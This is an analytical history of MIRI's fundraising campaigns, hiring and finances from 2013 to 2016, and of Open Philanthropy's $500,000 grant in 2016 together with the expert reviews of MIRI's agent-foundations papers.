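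The essay could not have caused these reforms, which were complete or under way when it appeared, but the interview came early enough to have contributed. The reply on MIRI's behalf that disowned some of the interview answers also cited the strategic plan as one step MIRI had since taken to explain how it would use new money. This shows that MIRI knew the interview had left a bad impression, but not that it wrote the plan for that reason.

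There is better evidence for other causes of the reforms. Willey had introduced monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December, both before Karnofsky's interview. The theft had already led MIRI to watch its bank accounts more closely. When Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable asking people to donate because he could see how MIRI worked from the inside. He said that as director he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. He noted that several of the reforms came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

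The essay's clearest effect was on MIRI's writing. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser each published a long reply within about two months, and Yudkowsky's gave MIRI a detailed public position on tool AI.

The only evidence that the essay prompted MIRI's turn to mathematics is that the turn came afterwards. MIRI held its first mathematics workshop six months after the essay, in November 2012. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again in October 2013. By then the staff were organising more workshops, and Yudkowsky was about to write up open problems in Friendly AI. Paul Christiano was extending a result from the first workshop, on how a mathematical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

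This was closer to the narrow, checkable research that Karnofsky found easier to judge. But he had also said that such research would probably be useless and might be harmful, so MIRI seems unlikely to have done more of it to satisfy him. A simpler explanation is that MIRI had always meant to form a research team. Muehlhauser implied this in July 2012, when he wrote that until very recently it had lacked the money and the following to begin.

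The refusal also had little traceable direct effect on funding. GiveWell had never recommended MIRI, so it had no recommendation to withdraw. Some readers may have stopped giving, but at least two gave more, announcing gifts of $3,000 and $1,100 under Muehlhauser's reply. The fall in MIRI's spending in 2013 is a poor measure of lost support because MIRI no longer ran the Singularity Summit.

Karnofsky still described reducing the risk of human extinction as a promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further. Those who commented on his draft included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Cari Tuna of Good Ventures. Karnofsky was working at Open Philanthropy by 2016, when it made its first grant to MIRI.

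## Annual fundraisers and the hiring they were meant to pay for, 2013–2016

MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) told donors that qualified researchers were available if MIRI could afford to hire them, and that MIRI planned to spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. MIRI ran seven more public campaigns over the next four years. The sums below come from MIRI's own reports, and the totals for the four matching campaigns include the matching money.

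| Campaign | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $200,000, doubled by a match | $400,000 |
| Winter 2013–14 | Enough to claim a $250,000 match | Claimed in full |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000, doubled by a match | Over $400,000 |
| Winter 2014–15 | $100,000, doubled by a match | Over $200,000 |
| Summer 2015 | Five targets, $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 from 263 donors |
| Winter 2015 | Four targets, $150,000 to $6 million | $351,298 from 175 donors |
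| Autumn 2016 | Three targets, $750,000 to $1.25 million | $589,248 from 251 donors |

### The matching campaigns, 2013–2014

In each of the first four campaigns, MIRI set a deadline and found large donors who promised to match everyone else's gifts up to a limit. For MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev offered $200,000 to match gifts made by 15 August. On the last evening, MIRI announced on Facebook that it was $555 short. Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later, according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013).

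Peter Thiel funded the winter match alone. He offered a dollar for each dollar from existing donors, and three dollars for each dollar from anyone who had previously given less than $5,000 and now gave at least that much. MIRI (2013) reported that Patrick LaVictoire completed the match three weeks early. MIRI hired LaVictoire, a mathematician, fifteen months later.

MIRI did not say in these appeals how many people it would hire. In the summer it expected to take several years to recruit enough top mathematicians to launch a research team. In the winter it said it would hire people it had met at its workshops as they became available for full-time work.

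The first two hires followed an unexpected gift. Late in 2013 Muehlhauser decided to accept donations in XRP, the currency of the Ripple payment network, and asked Ripple's creator, Jed McCaleb, for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. His XRP was worth about $525,000 when it arrived at the end of the year, and was MIRI's largest gift up to that point. MIRI (2014) told supporters in January that this gift and the winter campaign should pay for the start of a full-time research team.

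The price of XRP then rose. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that by late March MIRI had sold about a quarter of its holding for $227,000, over 70% more than that quarter was worth when McCaleb gave it. The following summer, McCaleb launched another currency, Stellar, and more than 3,000 account holders sent some to MIRI. MIRI left these gifts out of its campaign total because their value was so unstable, according to its *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014).

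McCaleb later wrote in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters* that he expected human-level AI much sooner than people had imagined, and that its effects could be very good or very bad. Muehlhauser described him as a fan of MIRI's research.

In March 2014 MIRI hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, which gave it three full-time Friendly AI researchers. Sixteen months later it still had three, because LaVictoire had joined but Soares had become executive director when Muehlhauser left for Open Philanthropy.

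Lack of money does not explain this. Between March 2013 and February 2014, MIRI raised $1.04 million from Thiel, Tallinn and other individuals, excluding McCaleb's gift, and it spent $0.70 million in calendar 2013. It set a goal of $1.7 million for the following year, which Muehlhauser admitted it might well miss. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) put the year's contributions at $1,237,557, well short of the goal but more than the $0.95 million it spent in 2014. The surplus went into reserves, which by mid-2015 would cover about a year of spending.

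A shortage of candidates is a better explanation. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) asked donors to support MIRIx, a network of independent discussion and research groups, "largely to grow the pool of people" MIRI could plausibly hire over the next couple of years. That winter, MIRI gave the same reason. It was also moving staff time towards mathematics. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI would leave most public outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere.

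Few donors seem to have been first drawn to MIRI by its mathematics. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave, and about 35 replied. Nearly all thought the mission highly important, and about half also said they were excited about the new technical research and its results. Twenty-one had first encountered MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong or an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. An anonymous donor in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) had already been persuaded by discussions on Less Wrong and looked through the papers mainly as "sanity-checking". These donors trusted a community they knew, and most probably could not have judged a proof.

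### A competitive grant and the end of matching

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, ran a grant competition in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI won $299,310. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), $250,000 of this was for its own research over three years and $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a forecasting project with a separate budget.

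The Future of Life Institute's page for the larger grant, *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, lists Fallenstein as the investigator. Its summary proposes toy models of the safety problems that powerful AI would raise, and compares them with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 toy model of a multistage rocket, made long before anyone could build one.

MIRI had been applying for grants since late 2013 and had received none by the following April, so the award mattered as a sign that a funder other than its usual supporters would pay for this research. The amount was modest. If spread evenly, the $250,000 came to about $83,000 a year, a twentieth of what MIRI spent in 2015. MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, won a second grant of $75,000 from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Most of that was for a postdoctoral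 researcher under Russell to study how to design AI systems with no incentive to resist correction.

In the same July announcement, MIRI gave up donation matching. It conceded that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not smaller donors claimed the match, and noted that GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had questioned whether matching worked. MIRI had told donors in each of the four earlier campaigns that a match would "double your impact", but a small donor's $100 brought in only $100 if Thiel or Tallinn would have given the matching money anyway.

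### The summer 2015 campaign

In 2015, MIRI invited donors to choose how fast it should grow (MIRI, 2015). When the campaign opened on 17 July, MIRI had three researchers and enough money for two more, who would start in August and September. Soares (2015) set out five fundraising targets and what MIRI would do if it reached each one.

| Target | What MIRI would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Hire one to three more researchers and keep a year's runway |
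| $500,000 | Reach ten core researchers over the year, and hire one or two type theorists |
| $1.5 million | Employ someone to recruit leading mathematicians worldwide, and make better job offers |
| $3 million | Improve its operations, hold specialised conferences and programming tournaments, and start to lengthen its runway |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

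MIRI's plans for the second target were the most specific. In *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), Soares explained that MIRI wanted a programming language of the kind type theorists study, in which a program can serve as a mathematical proof. Programs in this language would be able to examine and check other programs written in it. Researchers could then use working code to study how a program might reason about programs like itself, which they had until then studied only with equations on whiteboards. Soares also suggested a practical use, an operating system with a checker that could verify whether a more powerful checker could safely replace it. The same $500,000 would let MIRI begin paying the summer salaries of professors who visited to work on shared problems.

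By the morning of the last day, 31 August, donors had given $543,373. The final total of $631,957 beat MIRI's previous record by more than $200,000, mainly because many more people than before gave between $5,000 and $50,000. It passed the second target but fell far short of the third.

MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced three hires. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic trader, would start the next morning. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, would join in the autumn, and Scott Garrabrant at the end of the year, after finishing a doctorate in mathematics. Critch filled a September position that MIRI could already afford before the campaign, so the new money could have funded at most two of the three hires. Bárász then postponed his start for personal reasons, and MIRI entered 2016 with six full-time researchers.

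Donors had met the fundraising target for ten researchers, but a year after the campaign MIRI had seven research staff, one of them an assistant. Two more people had agreed to join. That December MIRI was still looking for a type theorist, though an intern had begun part of the work.

Garrabrant was the clearest gain. He had stood out at a three-week summer programme that MIRI sponsored to train possible researchers, and he became the lead author of *Logical Induction* the following year. But he had produced results as an unpaid or part-time collaborator before he joined the staff, so although the salary paid for more of his time, it does not by itself explain the discovery.

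 MIRI called such collaborators research associates, and it set aside money for them in its next budget.

### What a year of research cost

MIRI (2015) published that budget when it opened its winter campaign in December. It planned to spend $1,825,000 over the next twelve months:

- $700,000 on existing researchers and contractors
- $150,000 on new researchers
- $475,000 on administrative staff
- $250,000 on office rent and other business costs
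- $250,000 on workshops, retreats and fellowships

New researchers accounted for only 8% of the total. Most of what donors gave kept the existing organisation running, and each hire added a salary that MIRI would have to raise money for again the next year.

The first winter target, $150,000, would maintain MIRI's runway in early 2016, and $450,000 would make MIRI much more confident that it could sustain its growth. MIRI raised $351,298. In MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), Soares estimated that a team of about ten researchers would need close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. MIRI later put its 2015 income at about $1.6 million.

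Board member Blake Borgeson narrowed the gap with a $300,000 gift in 2016. It equaled about a sixth of that year's budget and made up more than half of the total MIRI credits to him. MIRI mentioned the gift in its autumn appeal without naming him, and said in the same sentence that it had expanded its research and operations teams.

### The autumn 2016 campaign

MIRI ran one campaign in 2016, from 16 September to 31 October. This time MIRI (2016) defined its targets by how much risk it could take in hiring. With $750,000 it could carry out its growth plans cautiously. With $1 million it could make hires it was less sure of, at some risk of its runway falling below a year. With $1.25 million it could grow faster than Soares expected without that risk.

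Donations came in slowly. With four days left MIRI had about $384,000, and it finished at $589,248, roughly $160,000 below the lowest target. MIRI's best guess, in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. During the campaign, Soares had also raised the possibility that some donors might have concluded that Open Philanthropy, which had just announced its $500,000 grant, would now take care of MIRI's funding.

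### Gregory Lewis's objection

Soares was answering Gregory Lewis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. Soares had posted MIRI's case for donations there in October. He argued that only a small fraction of possible designs for very intelligent AI could be made safe, and that developers were unlikely to find such a design unless they understood in some detail how their systems reasoned. MIRI therefore looked for the largest gaps in existing theory.

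He also named a benchmark that he called very ambitious. He wanted there to be, by 2020, a version of AIXI that was part of the world it reasoned about. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and in its standard form the agent is separate from its environment.

Lewis had complained four and a half years earlier that MIRI had few tangible accomplishments, and he now thought little had changed. He was willing to accept an unusual approach, because AI risk was so poorly understood that variety seemed desirable, but he was more worried about the quality of the results. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been largely unimpressed by the papers they read, and Lewis saw little sign of endorsements, collaborations or industry interest that might have outweighed their opinion. He did not think this record justified spending $2 million a year or asking for more than $1 million in new donations.

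Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that a charity could do valuable research that brought neither profits nor academic publications, and that recreating the pressure to publish would be a mistake. He was defending MIRI's freedom to work differently, but his reply gave donors no way to tell good unpublished work from bad.

Soares gave a more specific answer about two of the papers. In 2015 MIRI had found two methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. One kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so two mutually exclusive claims never had probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI said that using either method seemed to rule out using the other. Soares agreed that the proofs were easy, and said one had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing that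 a good reasoner needed both abilities and that the obvious ways of getting them conflicted. That observation had led to logical induction, which combined both abilities.

Lewis thought MIRI should have sent the reviewers its most technically impressive work. He wrote that if even reviewers who had worked with MIRI could not see the value of its research, MIRI looked more like "a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares took the blame for explaining the research badly and accepted that cautious donors could reasonably wait for clearer successes. An academic from another field had the impression that respect for MIRI was rising in universities.

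Soares's account of the two papers is believable, and logical induction is good evidence for it. But donors could see the value of the earlier work only after the later result, and Lewis was asking what they should conclude before then. Lewis lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

Lewis also suggested that the critical review had made donors less enthusiastic, which would help explain the slow campaign. MIRI thought people were waiting for December. This explanation fits somewhat better, since donors made up the missing $160,000 by 22 December. But they may also have been responding to MIRI's warnings about the shortfall, so the recovery does not rule out Lewis's explanation.

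### Money or candidates

MIRI said in its *November 2016 Newsletter* that it was well placed to expand its research staff and try out several possible hires, but only if it felt confident about its funding over the next few years. One person who first gave to MIRI that winter, despite not fully endorsing its work, similarly thought that extra money there was likely to produce extra research. The donor believed that AI safety projects elsewhere mostly lacked people, whereas MIRI had built up a supply of candidates and had just missed its fundraising target.

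For 2016, however, MIRI expected to spend about $1.75 million, some $75,000 less than planned, because it had hired fewer researchers than expected. The $75,000 was half of what it had set aside for new researchers. Soares had said in 2015 that MIRI could reach only about ten researchers in the near term without a major increase in recruiting, however much donors gave.

Both could be true, because paying a researcher for one year is much easier than promising a salary indefinitely. MIRI expected to need $2–2.2 million in 2017 and its campaign to bring in about four-fifths of a year's donations. If the campaign raised $750,000, the year's donations would come to about $940,000. With a likely renewal of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 and a last FLI payment of $80,000, MIRI would have $1.52 million, at least $480,000 less than its budget. Only the $1.25 million target would have roughly covered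 a year's costs.

Until 2015, finding suitable people was the main limit on growth. In 2016 it still slowed hiring, but funding now also limited how many salaries MIRI could safely commit to. After donors closed the funding gap that December, Soares said he would plan for more staff growth in the coming year.

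## Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant of 2016 and its stated doubts

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 in general support in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced the award on 6 September as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy also published a long account of why it doubted the research, and anonymous reviews by some of the specialists it had consulted.

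The account mainly reflected the judgments of three people, including Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend MIRI in 2012. Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published on the day of the announcement, listed the dangers of advanced AI first. In 2012 he had assumed that some group of computer scientists must be the experts on these dangers, and that they ignored MIRI because they had good arguments against it. He then moved to San Francisco, met more people who worked in AI, and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject and often had no particular reason for dismissing it. In the longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise".

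Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work on the risks from AI, but there was no obvious profession it could ask about MIRI's mathematics, so it put together its own panel.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had once argued with Karnofsky about small probabilities, led the investigation for Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, who handled its AI grants, focused on the research agenda. They asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. More money would let MIRI hire more people, so the work of recent hires was a reasonable guide to what a grant would buy.

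All five results under review belonged to a part of agent foundations that MIRI called highly reliable agent design. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this as working out how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers did not foresee.

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, gave proof-checking software a way to reason about software much like itself.
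- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, proposed a standard for estimating the answers to problems that are too hard to compute exactly.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, described how a program's probabilities for unproved mathematical statements should respect the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, asked how a program can learn to predict computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.
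- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, combined the strengths of the previous two.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christopher Olah at Google Brain and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each of these papers had two outside reviewers except Fallenstein and Kumar's, which had one because few people had the right background. No outsider reviewed logical induction because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews.

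Beckstead asked the outsiders whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing time. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and how much further work of the same kind would help with the risks from AI.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the case for the agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Finally, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss the research.

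### The verdict on the papers

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of their reviews, three for each finished paper.

They were hardest on *Asymptotic Convergence*. In that paper a program must decide which of several forecasters to trust, but it learns the true answers late, and the delays can grow without limit. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor showed that no method can always keep up with the best forecaster, but that their algorithm will eventually match a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions from the information available.

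One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and that writing the argument up correctly would take a month or two because the published proof had gaps. An adviser objected that the paper assumed away the hard part, since if a forecaster is known to do as well on long computations as on short ones, it is already fairly obvious that a program can learn from the short ones.

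The outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* doubted that it would help anyone reason with limited computing power. One noted that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, meaning it grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6. A user who stopped the algorithm early would probably have no general way to tell how far its estimate was from the final value. The same reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" without "real computer science sensibilities", but admitted looking at their other papers only casually.

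An adviser raised a problem more directly related to safety. The guarantees in *Inductive Coherence* concern what a program will believe eventually, so a program could satisfy them and still be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. The adviser preferred research on faults in existing systems, such as the tendency of Q-learning, a common method of training programs by reward, to overestimate how good a situation is. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the paper.

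Fallenstein and Kumar did much better. Their problem arises when a program may install a new version of itself only after proving the new version safe. If the new version will approve its own successors by the same kind of proof, the old version has to prove that such proofs are reliable. It can't fully do this, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a reasonably powerful, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency.

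In Fallenstein and Kumar's solution, a program that can oversee n generations of updates may approve a successor that can oversee n − 1, and so on down to zero. Each extra generation requires the program to assume that one more extremely large infinite set exists. They also wrote software that proves the necessary theorems automatically.

The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet applied the method to an actual self-updating program. One adviser considered the paper the most impressive of the MIRI work they knew, but less promising than usual as safety research, because real AI systems would probably use rules of thumb rather than prove theorems about themselves. Another rated it about as promising as other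 safety research they had seen proposed.

Kosoy's draft divided its reviewers. Open Philanthropy did not publish those reviews, because it released only the ones for finished work.

### The verdict on the agenda

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It was less sure of the second conclusion. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial, though some thought the solutions would be useful if anyone could find them.

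They agreed much more strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on data, without anyone writing down the rules by which the trained network reasons. One reviewer expected that people would have to train systems to reason well and then learn from experience how reliable they were. A theory of ideal reasoning would have little application to such a system.

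Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. He had also thought about these questions the longest, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might better understand how MIRI's work could help.

Open Philanthropy compared the amount of progress in all the reviewed output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might achieve in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

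This comparison annoyed even some people who shared the doubts. Gregory Lewis, who criticized MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it harsh because the papers were only a selection. In the same discussion, under MIRI's autumn appeal, Soares counted ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Dividing MIRI's whole budget by the number of papers in the comparison therefore wouldn't show what a paper cost.

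Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". He thought much of MIRI's contribution was stating problems precisely, after which solving them might be easy. A student can make quick progress by filling in the details of an established subject, whereas MIRI was trying to start a new one. He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics students he knew at Oxford.

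He and Open Philanthropy may not have disagreed much. The advisers' estimate seems about right for the difficulty of the theorems, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's. It is a weaker guide to the value of choosing the questions, but that value depends on whether the questions matter for safety, which most of the advisers doubted.

### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to predict what the reviewers would say. Soares (2016) published his forecasts and his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers. His forecasts for the outside reviewers were as follows.

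| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% |

If the four verdicts were independent, these figures implied an even chance that at least one paper would get a good review. One did, though Soares had given it only a 10% chance. He had correctly predicted that reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would complain that it ignored standard methods, but had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect. When a reviewer found the gaps in the proof, Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

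Yudkowsky explained in advance why good work might look unimpressive. He expected any technique that ended up in a safe AI to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and he expected a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. This is a sensible warning against judging research by its difficulty, but many worthless ideas are also simple, so donors would still need another way to recognise good ones.

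MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. Soares agreed that neither of Garrabrant's two papers was compelling on its own. He was less worried about the running time, because MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing theories of ideal learning cannot run on any computer, so he considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress. He thought the faults in Q-learning were worth fixing, but that the many machine learning researchers would probably address them without MIRI.

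Soares agreed with the advisers that people would probably build the first AI more intelligent than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. He considered this far more dangerous than they did, and he gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which kind of AI came first. The advisers had mostly asked whether MIRI's theory would help with the AI that people were likely to build, but part of MIRI's aim was to get people to build a different kind. For that to work, a handful of mathematicians would have to redirect a large and fast-growing field. Soares left his reasons for thinking this possible to later posts.

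Soares also objected to how Open Philanthropy had used the papers. MIRI had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result because it was interested in the conflict between them, but the reviewers assessed each paper separately. MIRI had also submitted a paper on how agents can form accurate expectations about other agents as complex as themselves, and Soares put its chance of a good outside review at 40% or more. He later wrote in comments under MIRI's appeal that Open Philanthropy had left this paper out because it did not meet other criteria. He thought the episode was an honest misunderstanding. He had meant that the chosen papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical ability, but Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence.

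### What an unimpressed reviewer can show

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had predicted the outcome. MIRI had said that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this was probably true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, it is not obvious that a donor should learn anything from the reviews. The usual rule for revising a belief is

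odds after = odds before × Pr(unimpressed, if progress) ÷ Pr(unimpressed, if no progress).

MIRI had said only that an unimpressed verdict was likely whether or not it had made real progress. If the verdict was equally likely in both cases, it should not have changed a donor's opinion, but the two probabilities could have differed. Suppose a donor thought there was a 50% chance that MIRI had made real progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 95% of the time if it had not. An unimpressed verdict would then lower the donor's estimate to about 46%, while a favourable one would raise it to 80%. With numbers like these, the review was well worth doing because a favourable verdict would have changed a donor's mind a great deal, though the unimpressed one should have changed it only slightly.

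The details of the reviews partly support MIRI and partly count against it. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar shows that an outsider could recognise difficult work from MIRI, at least in a subject with specialists. The gaps in the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof were a real fault, which explaining MIRI's motives would not have fixed. But the reviewer who found them also asked why the paper had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show how that method fails. The reviewer seems to have read too quickly here, as MIRI had feared.

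MIRI's warning applies less to the advisers, who knew more about its aims and could discuss them. Soares had given a 45% chance that the advisers would see good progress on MIRI's agenda in *Inductive Coherence*, and a 50% chance for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. By his own estimates, their opinions were about as likely to be favorable as not, so they were worth having.

The 100 hours Dewey spent should have been the most informative part of the process, but they went badly. In the discussion under MIRI's appeal, Soares said that Dewey had asked him how, specifically, an AI would fail if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. By his account, Soares tried to answer when he should have explained that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the 100 hours, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and Soares discovered that many of the ideas he thought he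 had conveyed had come across quite differently.

Cotton-Barratt had had similar conversations with MIRI. When its researchers failed to explain an idea, he became less confident in it, since natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But he had also known them to fail repeatedly and then succeed more than a year later. They had eventually persuaded him that decision theory could matter for AI safety, which he had doubted.

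Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, replied that this was normal in a field that had not yet agreed on its foundations. She thought outside evaluations were unreliable at that stage, and that such a field would probably develop faster if its researchers had secure funding and did not have to worry about whether others found their work useful. She accepted that this might make the typical researcher less productive, but expected it to help the few who produced most of the value. Her description of the problem is convincing, but a funder who followed her advice completely could never tell when to stop paying. Open Philanthropy decided to fund MIRI for a limited time and then reassess.

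### Why it gave, and how it chose the amount

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making the grant, the first being that its review might have been wrong. MIRI had worked on the dangers of AI for years when hardly anyone else did. If MIRI's research was better than it looked, the money could do a great deal of good, especially because universities and public agencies were unlikely to provide it.

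Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that did not depend on the quality of the papers. It thought the grant would increase the number of people working on AI safety without drawing many away from the leading AI labs, where it guessed they would do more good. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about controlling AI, and Open Philanthropy wanted some researchers to look for ways the standard approaches could fail. It also thought MIRI's new machine learning agenda might prove more useful, although it was not confident that MIRI would be particularly good at this work.

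Part of the grant rewarded MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing in depth since 2001 about how to give an AI goals that match human values, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had also helped to start two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented students. The grant also compensated MIRI for taking part in the investigation. GiveWell sometimes paid charities for this, and MIRI had put in several times the usual effort.

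Open Philanthropy said that it had tried hard to understand MIRI's research, which it described as MIRI's core work, but remained unconvinced of the research's value. It worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience with machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, or afraid of being associated with it.

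Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. MIRI would need the top figure to expand its core staff as fast as possible, and Open Philanthropy would probably have promised it for two years. It settled on $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to give similar sums to good academic researchers in the field, though not to the very best. It rated MIRI's research alone below those researchers' work, but thought MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference.

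The $500,000 was a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of about $2 million. MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other sources in 2016, so the grant would bring its income to $2.1–2.5 million. A grant of $1.5 million would have brought it to $3.1–3.5 million, within the range Soares was aiming for.

The larger grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, at $250,000 to $375,000 each if all the money is divided among them. At that rate, $500,000 would pay for one or two. MIRI might not have filled all the extra posts quickly, since it was already hiring more slowly than planned. Still, Open Philanthropy refused the larger grant mainly because it had a low opinion of agent foundations, and that opinion therefore cost MIRI up to $1 million a year.

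MIRI could spend the smaller grant as it chose, and said the money would go towards both agendas and help it double its research team again.

Open Philanthropy's Beckstead and Dewey later named MIRI as one of ten "reasonably strong options" for individual donors, according to an update under MIRI's appeal. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, by then worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in the grant decision. He commented under Cotton-Barratt's post that he had also given to MIRI that year, and that his reaction to the review was strikingly similar to Cotton-Barratt's.

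### Possible conflicts of interest

Christiano had worked with MIRI before he advised Open Philanthropy on it. Open Philanthropy said that MIRI's older papers might include collaborations with him, and gave this as another reason for preferring recent work by newer staff. Cotton-Barratt admired MIRI's work on the foundations of game theory, and guessed that Open Philanthropy had left it out of the review because one of its advisers was a co-author. If he was right, the precaution, though sensible, excluded some of MIRI's strongest work.

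Christiano was not an outsider. He reviewed MIRI's results, including logical induction, and liked them more than the other advisers did, but he had also helped to develop the same ideas. A reader can't tell how much of his enthusiasm came from that involvement and how much from deeper understanding. Dewey had also worked with MIRI before, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's commitment to effective altruism in its favour, though many of Open Philanthropy's own staff belonged to that movement. MIRI's staff read the account of the grant before publication, but the final text was not flattering.

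One other connection could have worked against MIRI. All four advisers had recently written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different set of research problems, closer to ordinary machine learning. They may have written it because they already doubted approaches like MIRI's, or they may have judged MIRI more severely because they had an alternative. Open Philanthropy did not discuss this in its account. The outside reviewers had no obvious stake in either agenda, and most of them were also unimpressed, so the advisers' preferences are unlikely to explain the whole verdict.

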